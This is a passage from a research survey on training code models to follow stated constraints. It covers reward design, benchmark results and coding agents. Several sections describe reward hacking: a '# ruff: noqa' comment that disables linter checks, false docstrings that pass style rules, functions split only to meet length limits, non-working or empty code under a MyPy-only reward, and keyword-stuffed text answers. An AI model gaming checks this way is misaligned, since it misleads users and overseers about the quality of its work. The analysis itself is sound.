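| No line longer than N characters | None | Absent |
| At most N branches in each function | Number of `if` statements | Close |
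| Docstrings (descriptions placed inside the code) in a given format | None | Absent |
| `OSError` instead of its older names | None | Absent |
| `pathlib` instead of `os`, `glob` and `open` for handling files | Banned functions | Close |

Five examples are too few to represent all 30, but the categories also suggest little overlap. The library has two types of constraint on comments and none on error handling or docstrings. SWE-IF also includes constraints on text outside the code, such as adding an explanation in JSON format after it. Huang and colleagues' training prompt forbids any text outside the code, so their training could make a model worse at following those constraints.

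MultiCodeIF and CIFE probably have even less in common with IFCodeEvolve's library of constraint types. Every type in that library concerns how the code is written, while many of MultiCodeIF's types need a judge and some of CIFE's constraints concern the program's output.

### Which gains came from familiar types?

Neither group that trained a code model reports its scores by constraint type, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from types that were in the training data. The total scores do put some limits on that amount.

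Yan and colleagues give the number of constraints in each CodeIF category. If the types within a category are equally common, about 44% of the constraints in the suite are of a type used in training, 43% are of a similar type, and 13% are of a type absent from training. The counts cover four programming languages, so the shares for the Python tasks may differ somewhat.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B met 59.9% of CodeIF's constraints before training with IFCodeEvolve and 84.4% afterwards, a gain of 24.5 points. If it started at about 60% on all three kinds of constraint, rising to 100% on the "same" constraints would have added about 18 points (0.44 × 40). The other two kinds must then have added at least six or seven points. The "absent" constraints could have added at most five, so some of the gain must have come from the third kind.

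Seed-Coder-8B gained 11.8 points from a starting score of 73.4%. The "same" constraints could account for the whole gain only if the model had reached a perfect score on them, which is very unlikely.

Assuming equal starting scores across categories is reasonable. In the original CodeIF results, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored between 42% and 58% in every category. Its lowest score was in structural control, which the library covers best. Adjusting for these differences hardly changes the 18-point limit.

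So the improvement probably spread beyond exact matches, at least to closely related constraints, which is better than pure template fitting. But the improvement could also come from cleaner output or tidier code in general, and the six absent types remain almost untested. The trained model might have become better or worse at line length without changing the total much.

Huang and colleagues could answer part of this question without further training by sorting their existing verdicts by constraint type, since their judge returns a separate yes or no for every constraint. The Python part of CodeIF should contain roughly 570 constraints of types absent from the training set, enough to detect a change of about eight points.

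The three constraint types that reverse a training requirement may be the most revealing: "avoid global variables", "avoid `switch`" and "this variable must not be global". IFCodeEvolve's library can only require global variables and `switch` or `match` statements, not forbid them. Most Python programs use neither, so an untrained model should already do well on these bans. A drop in its score on them after training would be strong evidence that it had learned to produce whatever construct the prompt mentions. Yan and colleagues noticed something like this in untrained models, which often wrote `if` statements when told not to.

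Error handling, docstring formats and explanations outside the code remain untested because no one has reported results for either group's trained models on SWE-IF, MultiCodeIF or CIFE. Even SWE-IF would test error handling only lightly. Error handling accounts for about 6% of its constraints on library-heavy tasks and 1% on contest problems, or about 400 of nearly 11,000 constraints overall.

### Is covering the common conventions enough?

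People who train code models might reasonably question whether this overlap matters. Most Python projects choose from a few naming styles, docstring formats and line lengths, and they enforce them with the same handful of tools. If a training set covers nearly everything that people ask for, a model that has learned only those types of constraint will serve them well.

The argument is sound but limited, and the training sets so far don't fit it well. SWE-IF draws most of its types from a linter that many projects use. IFCodeEvolve's library has no exact match for any of the five examples above, though it does train models to start variable names with a given prefix and, after tightening, to put digits in them. A training set meant to cover common conventions would need a different list of constraints.

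Projects also add their own rules. A payments team may require amounts of money to be whole numbers of pence, or allow only `storage.py` to open the database. A program could check either rule, but no general list would include them. A model also most needs to read the request for rules like these. It can use snake_case by default, and an automatic formatter can fix most long lines afterwards, but neither the model's defaults nor the formatter helps with a rule that exists in only one company.

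Some private rules are familiar types of constraint with new parameters. For example, "Don't import `sqlite3` outside `storage.py`" bans a library with one exception. Training on a broad range of bans might well help a model follow such a rule, but existing results don't show how much.

### A test that would separate transfer from template fitting

The five groups in IFCodeEvolve's library would make a good starting point. One would train the same model in three ways:

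- The full version trains on constraints from all five groups.
- The withheld version leaves out one whole group. This needs five runs, one for each group.
- The control trains on the same problems without any constraints, and only the functional tests count towards the reward.

All of them then face constraints from the withheld group. If s is the constraint-level score on those constraints, the share of the gain that transfers is

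$$T = \frac{s_{\text{withheld}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose the withheld group is control flow, and the control scores 60%, the full version 85% and the withheld version 64%. Then T = (64 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.16, and most of the gain depended on practising control flow. A value near 1 would mean that practice on other constraints had worked almost as well. The ratio means little when the full version barely beats the control, so the three scores should appear next to it.

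Leaving out one group of constraints can require removing constraints from other groups too. For example, list comprehensions are listed under language features in the library, but replacing a loop with one is practice in control flow, so leaving out control flow would mean removing them as well. Some finished training problems also combine constraints from different groups in one sentence, such as "exactly one list comprehension and one `while` loop". Generating new problems from the reduced library would therefore be safer than editing the old ones.

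The control could fall behind only because it had fewer useful problems. Many of the source problems are basic exercises, and without constraints all eight attempts will often succeed, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. A useful second control would keep the constraints in the prompt but reward only passing the functional tests. If that model did as well as the full version, the checkers would have contributed nothing.

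The test should state each constraint in wordings that the training data never used, and include its reverse where that makes sense. For example, it should include both "use recursion" and "do not use recursion" and score them separately. Another team should write the test checkers from the English wording alone, and people should settle cases where these disagree with the training checkers, such as the `sign` function above.

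All of this requires a large test. Each group needs about 1,300 constraints for the test to reliably detect a five-point difference when scores are around 70%, or fewer if the analysis compares the models prompt by prompt. The Python part of IFEvalCode has only about 525 English constraints of all kinds combined.

The computing requirements look manageable. One full run, five withheld runs and two controls make eight runs, or 24 if each is done three times. Huang and colleagues trained on a single server with eight GPUs, which many university groups could match.

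Neither of the two papers with trained code models ran this test. The experiments on ordinary text each ran part of it. Wei and colleagues had a control without constraints, while Goldstein and colleagues and Pyatkin and colleagues withheld some kinds of constraint. Nobody appears to have done both for code.

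## Whether passing the checker means better code

Even if a training gain transferred to every new constraint type, the code might not be better. A higher score shows only that the code passes the checkers more often. The code may also do what the constraint's author wanted, or be easier to use and maintain, but passing does not guarantee either.

### Passing a check and missing its purpose

Zhong and colleagues check docstrings with Ruff's rules for a chosen convention. Under PEP 257, Python's basic convention, every public function needs a docstring, and its first line must be a command that ends in a full stop. This version of `digit_sum` meets those rules:

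```python
"""Number utilities."""

def digit_sum(n):
    """Return the largest digit of n."""
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return total
```

The docstring has the right form but is false, since the function returns the sum of the digits. A reader would be better off without it. The functional tests don't catch the error either, because they run the code without checking its documentation.

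Limits on function length have a similar weakness. People set them so that each function does one job that a reader can take in at once. Suppose a request allows at most four lines per function, and the model answers with this:

```python
def report(marks):
    total = sum(marks)
    mean = total / len(marks)
    return report_2(marks, mean)

def report_2(marks, mean):
    above = [m for m in marks if m > mean]
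    share = len(above) / len(marks)
    return mean, share
```

Both functions have exactly four lines, and the program works. But the model just split a six-line function in two, and the original was easier to read. Neither half does a complete job, and `report_2` returns one of its own arguments.

A model could even pass without changing any code, by adding the comment `# ruff: noqa`, which switches off the linter Ruff's rules for a whole file. Zhong and colleagues run 27 of their 30 constraint types through Ruff, and the helper function they print doesn't use the `--ignore-noqa` option, which would prevent this by making Ruff ignore such comments. They don't report that any model exploited this, and an untrained model would rarely write the comment unprompted. But if these checkers supplied the reward in training, a model that happened to add the comment could pass nearly every constraint,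 and training would make the comment more common.

Code can also follow a constraint as its author intended without being a better program. In Python, `IOError` is another name for `OSError`, so the SWE-IF constraint that requires `OSError` makes code more uniform without changing what it does. And a constraint can make good code fail its tests. Zhong and colleagues warn that replacing `open` with its `pathlib` equivalent can break tests that substitute a fake `open`, even though the new code would work on real files.

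### Three rewards for the same four attempts

How much these gaps matter in training depends on the reward. Take `digit_sum` again, with its three constraints: no recursion, exactly one `while` loop, and no line over 60 characters. This attempt meets all three and does nothing useful:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    while n < 0:
        n += 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the other three attempts are the corrected `while` loop, the one-line `sum`, and a correct recursive function with an overlong comment, which breaks every constraint. With f for passing the functional tests and c for the share of constraints met, as before, three possible rewards are:

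- the average of constraints met, r = c;
- all or nothing, r = 1 if the code passes its tests and meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise;
- a gated reward, r = f + fc, which counts constraints only if the tests pass.

The table gives each reward, followed by the advantage that GRPO would compute from it.

| Attempt | Tests | Constraints met | Average | All or nothing | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
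| Corrected `while` loop | pass | 3 of 3 | 1 (+0.82) | 1 (+1.73) | 2 (+1.09) |
| One-line `sum` | pass | 2 of 3 | 0.67 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 1.67 (+0.65) |
| Useless `while` loop | fail | 3 of 3 | 1 (+0.82) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.53) |
| Working recursion, overlong comment | pass | 0 of 3 | 0 (−1.63) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (−0.22) |

Averaging gives the useless loop the same score as the correct answer, so training would encourage both equally. All-or-nothing scoring gives only the corrected loop a higher score, and the other three attempts score the same.

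The gated reward reinforces the corrected loop most, then the `sum` answer, and penalises the useless loop most. It also scores working code that ignores the constraints higher than broken code that obeys them, whereas Huang and colleagues' reward, f + c + 2fc, gives both a score of 1. Most users would rather have the working recursion, although the gated version did worst in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

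None of the three rewards would penalise the false docstring or the function cut in half, since both pass the tests and the checkers.

### Over-optimisation in ordinary text

IF-RLVR, the text method described earlier, is a large-scale trial of the first design. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the scores for each constraint, with optional weights. With equal weights, the sum is equivalent to the average, because every attempt at a task has the same number of constraints and GRPO cancels the difference in scale.

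Training TÜLU-3-8B-DPO this way produced the gains reported earlier on familiar and new constraint types. But its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general chat quality, fell 36%, from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and grade-school maths fell by only one to two points. The training seems to have preserved most of the model's knowledge but made it worse at giving answers that people would want.

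In one extreme printed example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, four keywords, at least five uses of "interview" and six highlighted passages. The model repeats the required words in bold and never attempts the problem. Enough of this repetition satisfies all four constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, and the untrained model's answers scored higher on both. That comparison probably overstates the loss in quality, because the judge received the prompts without their constraints. A summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet looks bad to anyone who doesn't know the user asked for it. The AlpacaEval drop is better evidence, because that test doesn't hide added constraints from the judge.

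As a remedy, they added a preference reward from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Let V be the reward from the checkers and S the preference model's score. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the preference model's average score. If each constraint is worth 1, an answer that meets three constraints but scores poorly with the preference model gets 2.5, while one that meets two and scores well gets 3. The preference model's score can therefore outweigh one constraint but not two.

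| TÜLU-3-8B-DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward restored 84% of the lost AlpacaEval score, but the model kept only 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench, the suite with new constraint types. The training setup may explain some of the lost gain, because this run used eight attempts per prompt instead of 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000 or so. Still, when Yoon and colleagues changed the reward, they also saw better results on outside suites and a smaller gain on IFBench.

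Functional tests would catch the code equivalent of the flower-shop answer, but they don't measure whether a person would want to read or maintain the result.

### Adding static analysis to the reward

Static analysis tools, such as linters and type checkers, examine code without running it. Several groups have used their results as a training reward, but for general standards of quality rather than constraints stated in the request. Their experiments test how adding a checker to the reward affects working code, not whether a model follows instructions.

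The most informative study is *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called REAL. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with PPO. The reward is a weighted average of the share of functional tests passed and a quality score, which is 1 if a detector finds no problems and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

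They used two kinds of detector. For security, their own program traces whether input from a user can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without anything making it safe first. For maintainability they used MyPy, a tool that reports missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python, on problems from a collection called APPS. These are the maintainability results on 519 test problems, as percentages:

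| Model | Reward | Tests passed | MyPy passed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | No training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| | Tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| | MyPy only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| | Tests and MyPy | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 7B | No training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| | MyPy only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| | Tests and MyPy | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

When MyPy was the only reward, the smallest model learned to write programs that almost never worked, even though they almost always passed the check. In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues saw models return empty code or only comments, where a detector finds no faults. The larger models mostly avoided this problem. Functional success fell by 2.5 points for the 7B model and 3.3 points for the 3B model, which could be chance on a test of this size.

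Across all three datasets and three model sizes, rewarding only quality lowered functional success in eight of nine comparisons, while the combined reward raised it in all nine. Most of that rise came from the tests, since the combined reward usually gave functional scores equal to or slightly below those from tests alone. Adding the detector therefore improved quality with little loss of correctness, but it rarely made more programs work.

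In the tests-only runs, better coding alone did not raise constraint scores, which helps answer a question from earlier sections. The 7B model solved more problems but still failed MyPy about 85% of the time. On a set of 85 database tasks, training on tests alone cut its security pass rate from 88% to 6%. The tests rewarded any query that returned the right rows, whether or not it was safe. These results make it less likely that general coding ability explains the gains in the constraint papers. However, type annotations and safe queries are only two properties of code, and the basic prompts here didn't ask for annotations.

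Yao and colleagues also trained a supervised baseline on reference solutions that already met the standard. This raised the 7B model's MyPy pass rate to 87% but lowered its functional success from 59.0% to 52.6%. Training on good examples doesn't guarantee that a model's code will stay correct as it learns the required style.

The same kind of detector produces both the reward and the final quality score, so these results are weak evidence of better quality in a broader sense. Annotating every value as `Any`, which makes MyPy accept any type, will normally satisfy a check for missing annotations and suppress many mismatch errors, but it gives a reader no information about the types. Yao and colleagues don't report how often the trained models did this, and no programmers rated the code. Their claim that the detector beats security tests as a reward has the same problem, because they also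 use the detector to judge which model's code is secure. The functional scores, which don't depend on the detector, were nevertheless higher in all six comparisons.

### When a linter replaces the tests

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Execution* whether rewards that are easier to compute could entirely replace functional tests. They used two 7B diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising masked text instead of producing one word after another. They trained each model separately on each of five rewards: whether a script could extract the code, whether the code parsed, its score from the linter Pylint, its similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests it passed.

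These are the functional results on three benchmarks, in percent. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled answers passed every test.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| | Extractable code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| | Code that parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
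| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| | Extractable code | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| | Code that parses | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint was the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. In training DiffuCoder, it beat the test reward by 13 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, and by about a point or less on the other two benchmarks. It also made each round of sampling 9.4% faster.

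It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that cleaner code works better.

A simpler possible explanation for the 13-point gap is that the model may have scored about 65% on HumanEval before training, so the Pylint reward barely changed its score and the test reward lowered it. Rewarding only extractable code gave almost the same score as the Pylint reward, 65.2%, and that reward soon reaches its maximum, after which GRPO has almost no differences to learn from. This explanation is a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues give no scores for the models before training. They also ran each configuration only once and don't report the trained models' Pylint scores on the benchmarks.

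The training problems were so hard that most attempts failed and the test reward stayed near zero. Combining it with easier rewards didn't reliably help. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder scored 14.9% with tests alone and between 8.4% and 10.8% with the five combinations, but Dream-Coder improved with every combination, from 3.6% to as much as 11.1%. During training, the total reward rose mainly because the models mastered the easy parts, while test success hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues call this "reward dominance". Constraint training could fail in the same way if its reward adds many simple style checks to one difficult functional test.

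Unlike a test, a linter identifies the line at fault. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) used this to apply penalties from the linter Ruff to the words responsible, instead of giving every word the same reward or penalty. Their reward also covered syntax, functional tests and the flow of data through the program. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's success rate rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has stricter tests. The researchers didn't train a version without Ruff or without the targeted penalties, so either may have contributed nothing to these gains.

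### Constraints and correctness in models without this training

Zhong and colleagues didn't train any models, but their results give a reason to keep functional tests in the reward. With five constraints per problem, functional regression averaged 5.85% on library-heavy tasks and 6.61% on contest problems. For a model that solves half the problems, a relative loss of 5.85% is about three percentage points.

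The averages cover a wide range of results. With the constraints, Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did 16% worse on contest problems, while Claude 4 Opus did 2% better on library-heavy tasks. Three of Zhong and colleagues' 55 single-prompt results with five constraints show an improvement, although they write that success falls "across all models".

Some losses may occur because a constraint, such as a limit of two branches per function, forces a redesign that introduces a bug. Others may come from the tests, as with the fake `open`, though library constraints made up only about 2% of the constraints on library-heavy tasks and almost none of those on contest problems. Whatever the cause, a model that learned to obey more constraints without regard for correctness could lose more working programs than these averages suggest.

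### What human preference can and can't show

Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with human votes from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and its coding section had over 800,000 votes. For each model, they combined the share of single constraints it met, IF, with its functional success on the original problems, Func:

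$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{IF} + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{Func}$$

They then varied α to find the mix that best matched the ratings. On library-heavy tasks, the best weight on constraints was 0.4 when they correlated scores and 0.7 when they correlated model rankings. Contest problems gave similar weights. Constraint scores alone tracked the rankings better than functional success alone on library-heavy tasks, but worse on contest problems.

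The finding makes it plausible that people care about more than whether code runs. But the search included each score alone (α = 0 and α = 1), so the best result could not be worse than either, and some mix was almost certain to do better than both. Only the size of the lead is informative, and Zhong and colleagues measured it on the same 30 or so models they used to choose the weight.

Scores also match ratings only loosely among strong models. With a weight of 0.4 on library-heavy tasks, o4-mini scores 65.3 and GPT-5 scores 61.1, yet GPT-5's rating was 39 points higher.

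A correlation across models between constraint scores and human votes doesn't predict what would happen if someone trained a model on the checkers. Models that follow more constraints tend to be newer and better trained in general, so voters may be responding to other strengths, such as clearer explanations of the code or a better understanding of vague requests. Training on line lengths and docstring formats would raise the constraint score without necessarily improving anything else.

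The TÜLU results show that such a relationship may not hold under further constraint training. Across three successive versions of the 8B model, IFEval rose from 72.8 to 81.1 to 82.4, and AlpacaEval, a measure of chat quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 to 34.5. But when IF-RLVR raised the middle version's IFEval score further, its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third.

Functional tests in the reward should prevent the worst of this for code, but they don't detect what was wrong with the false docstring or the divided function. A direct comparison would be to train one model on functional tests and checkers and another on functional tests alone, then ask programmers to choose between their answers without knowing which model wrote them. None of the code studies described here reports such a comparison.

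## Multi-turn editing, repositories and coding agents

In the experiments so far, a model usually gets one message and writes one short answer. But programmers tend to ask a model for a change, read the result and ask for another. Many now use a coding agent, a model that runs in a loop and can open files, edit them and run commands. The agent's constraints may come from the user, from files in the project or from the software around the model.

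No known 2026 study trains a model on constraints for single functions and then tests it in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. The evidence on whether the gains transfer is therefore indirect, and the only controlled comparison uses ordinary text.

### Constraints that arrive one at a time

Pyatkin and colleagues ran that comparison. In the multi-turn version of their test, the conversation already contains a request and an answer, and the user now asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with IF-RLVR on single-turn prompts, on multi-turn conversations, or on a mixture:

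| Training data | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFEval, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixed | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

The model scored 31.3 on single-turn IFBench before training. Multi-turn training raised the score by three points, which could be due to chance, while training on the mixture raised it by more than 23. So practice at rewriting hardly helped the model follow new constraint types in a fresh answer.

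Carry-over in the other direction, from single-turn training to multi-turn tests, looks better. The model trained only on single prompts scored 71.7 on multi-turn IFBench, slightly above the one trained on rewriting. Pyatkin and colleagues write that multi-turn training mostly improves multi-turn results, but for this model this holds only for the familiar IFEval constraints. They give no multi-turn scores from before training, so the size of the gain from single-turn training is unknown.

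This test is also easier than a real editing session in one respect, because the constraint comes in the last message and no later edit can break it. Suppose a user first limits lines to 60 characters and later asks for type annotations. The opening line of `max_aggregate` from the earlier example was short:

```python
def max_aggregate(stdata):
```

With annotations, it has 68 characters:

```python
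def max_aggregate(stdata: list[tuple[str, int]]) -> tuple[str, int]:
```

The model has met the new constraint by breaking the old one.

Zhong and colleagues tested this kind of session on code, without training any models. The model first solved the plain problem, then received five constraints, one per turn. Only the final code was graded, on all five constraints and the functional tests. On average, models met every constraint more often this way than when they received all five in the first prompt, by 3 to 4.5 points on library-heavy tasks and around 8 on contest problems. The models also broke more working code. On library-heavy tasks, average functional regression was 9.3% with multi-turn editing, compared with just under 6% with a single prompt.

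Individual models didn't all follow this pattern. These are results with five constraints, in percent:

| Tasks | Model | All constraints met, single prompt | All constraints met, multi-turn | Functional regression, single prompt | Functional regression, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library-heavy | GPT-5 | 34.4 | 48.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| | Kimi K2 | 30.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| | Claude 4 Opus | 46.8 | 42.1 | −2.1 | 3.8 |
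| Contest | GPT-5 | 41.0 | 50.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| | Kimi K2 | 11.9 | 27.9 | 16.4 | 12.8 |
| | Claude 4 Opus | 35.2 | 43.7 | 9.0 | 2.3 |

The trade-off is an average over 31 models and doesn't predict well what a particular model will do. With multi-turn editing, Claude 4 Opus did worse on both measures for library-heavy code and better on both for contest problems. Of the seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues show in detail, five lost less functionality on contest problems with multi-turn editing.

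The order of the constraints also mattered. Models followed the first constraint most reliably when given a single prompt, and the last one most reliably in multi-turn editing. One plausible reason is that later edits undo earlier compliance, as in the line-length example. A training reward that checked only the newest constraint would miss these reversals, so rerunning every earlier checker and the functional tests after each edit would be safer.

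The problems that Huang and colleagues built would suit this kind of training, because their generator added constraints one at a time and checked the solution at each step. Each step could become a turn in a conversation.

### How much feedback repairs

A user can also point out a broken constraint and ask for another attempt. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* tested this with up to four rounds of repair. After a failure, the model received the original request, its previous code and the constraint it had violated. The percentages that met their constraints were:

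| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Four rounds repaired 55% of Claude's initial failures and 44% of GPT-4o's. The starting scores match those on MultiCodeIF's single-constraint tasks, so the experiment probably used those tasks. Repair may be harder with several constraints, when satisfying one constraint can violate another.

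The experiment also lacks a run in which the model retries without being told what went wrong. If each such retry had a 20% chance of success, four retries would repair 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of failures, slightly more than Claude repaired with feedback. The scores also don't measure functional correctness, and the results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that some repairs will break working code.

Even so, feedback is a serious alternative to training when a program can check the constraint. A team that already has a line-length checker can run it on every answer and send any failures back to the model. Training is more valuable when repeated attempts are expensive or nobody has written a checker.

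### Instructions from files, tools and earlier work

In a repository, some constraints apply to the agent's actions rather than the final code. For example, "Run the tests before you commit" concerns the order of those actions, so a checker that reads only the finished program can't verify it. The grader needs the trajectory, a record of what the agent wrote and which tools it used.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, graded agents on such records. Their suite, OctoBench, has 217 tasks in 34 prepared coding environments. Each task runs in one of three scaffolds, Claude Code, Kilo or Droid. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. Instructions in the suite come from seven sources:

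| Source | What it may require | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Language, tone or format of every reply | 100% |
| User's messages | The work itself, sometimes over several turns | 100% |
| Tool definitions | Correct arguments when the agent uses a tool | 91% |
| Reminders from the scaffold | Confidentiality, or how to use tools | 73% |
| Project files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Naming, import order, type annotations | 54% |
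| Skill files | A fixed procedure for one kind of job | 22% |
| Memory files | Continuing from recorded progress | 15% |

To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues ran a GPT-5.1-based reference agent 16 times on each task. GPT-5.1 then read the trajectories, proposed yes-or-no checks and merged them into one list per task. People helped review the lists, which have about 33 checks on average. In an audit of a sample, over 95% of the checks were clear and grounded in the task's instructions. Three language models judged each trajectory against its list, and Ding and colleagues averaged their scores.

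The eight models they tested passed between 80% and 86% of single checks but fully complied on only 10% to 28% of tasks. This is the usual gap between constraint-level and prompt-level scores, with a much longer list of constraints. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of checks and fully complied on 28% of tasks. If failures were independent, it would have fully complied on only about 0.6% (0.856³³). Some checks apply only if the agent takes a particular action, which shortens the lists a little, but failures must also cluster in some tasks. A model that gained a few points on single checks could therefore gain much more or much less on whole tasks, depending on which tasks the improvements fell in.

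OctoBench measures existing models and doesn't test constraint training. Its checks also cover both constraints and task completion, with 79% concerning formats, styles and policies and another 12.5% testing whether the agent implemented the required code. A higher total score therefore wouldn't necessarily mean better compliance with coding constraints.

Compliance in the suite varied with the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied fully on 17% of tasks in Claude Code but only 4% in Kilo, though the tasks differed between scaffolds, so the scaffold alone may not explain the gap. Full compliance also became less common as sessions grew longer for most models, but not for Claude Opus 4.5.

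In 32 further tasks, Ding and colleagues put two contradictory instructions in different places. Models followed the system prompt over project files in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and the user's message over project files in 67% to 96%. The samples are small, but project files had the lowest priority for every model. Training on single prompts with consistent instructions gives a model no practice in choosing between conflicting sources.

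Feedback also helped here. When Ding and colleagues added the failed checks to the user's message as explicit constraints, full compliance rose by 7 to 17 points in the four models they tested. This also moved rules from other sources into the user's message, so the gain may come partly from their new position. The study didn't compare this with a second attempt without feedback.

Coding agents can work under added constraints in a repository without completing fewer tasks. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark that constrains things like which files an agent may change and the order of its steps, compared the same tasks with and without constraints. Across 14 configurations, task completion was an average of 0.7 percentage points higher with constraints, though it fell in some. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found functional regression in single-turn use. Perhaps requiring an agent to validate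 its work helps it finish, whereas limiting branches only restricts the solution, but the average can't confirm this.

### Training for conversations and agents

Ren, He and colleagues (2025) claim in *Instructions are all you need* that training on text constraints carries over to agent and multi-turn tests. They used GPT-4o to add constraints to 3,000 ordinary instructions. They then turned each constrained instruction into a series of prompts, the first with one constraint and the last with up to five, so that the model could earn some reward before it had mastered the full set.

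Programs checked 23 of the constraint types. For the other 25, such as writing in a given style, Ren and colleagues trained a small judge without human labels. They labeled an answer to a prompt that included the constraint as a success, and an answer to the same prompt without it as a failure. Some of those labels must be wrong, because an answer can have a friendly tone even when the prompt doesn't require one. In a check, however, the labels agreed closely with human judgments. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on the average reward over all constraints.

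The two most relevant tests are AgentIF, which covers instructions for agents, and MultiChallenge, which covers multi-turn conversations. Changes are in points:

| Model | IFEval | AgentIF | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +21.6 | +5.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +5.0 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +2.6 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +9.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
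| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +16.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | +10.0 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | +8.8 | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +7.4 | +6.1 | +7.3 |

Ren and colleagues discuss these two tests by quoting the gains of the last model, which are unusually large. The average gain was 2.8 points on AgentIF and 3.6 on MultiChallenge, compared with 10 on IFEval, whose constraints resemble the training data. Fifteen of the 16 changes on the two outside tests were positive, so some improvement is likely. But the training data also included about 6,400 maths and science problems, with a reward for correct answers. Wei and colleagues found that maths training alone can raise constraint scores, and Ren and colleagues report no run that trained only on those problems. Neither outside test requires a model to change code in a repository.

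Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding agent partly on instruction following. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), they trained several specialist models and used them to teach one final model. They trained one specialist with reinforcement learning on single-turn coding, including complex instructions whose results a program could check by running the code. This is close to the training that Huang and colleagues used, but the text includes no separate score for instruction following. The final model also learned from specialists in web development, tool use and software engineering, so we can't tell from its results as an agent what the constraint training contributed.

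An agent uses a tool by writing a request in a format that its scaffold can parse. The format varies between scaffolds and may be JSON, tagged text or something like a Python function call. A model trained on only one format may write a sensible request that the scaffold can't parse. The Qwen team therefore trained with many tool-format templates. With the amount of data held fixed, using more templates improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects.

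That experiment supports varied training in general, just as wider parameter ranges helped in the text experiments. But it measures bug fixing and doesn't isolate formats the model had never seen. The Qwen team also tested formats from five scaffolds directly. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7%, close to the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, at 93.7%. GLM-4.7 scored 100% on one scaffold's format and 0% on another's. The team calls Qwen3-Coder-Next's result generalisation, but doesn't say whether the five formats appeared in training or give a score from before the template training.

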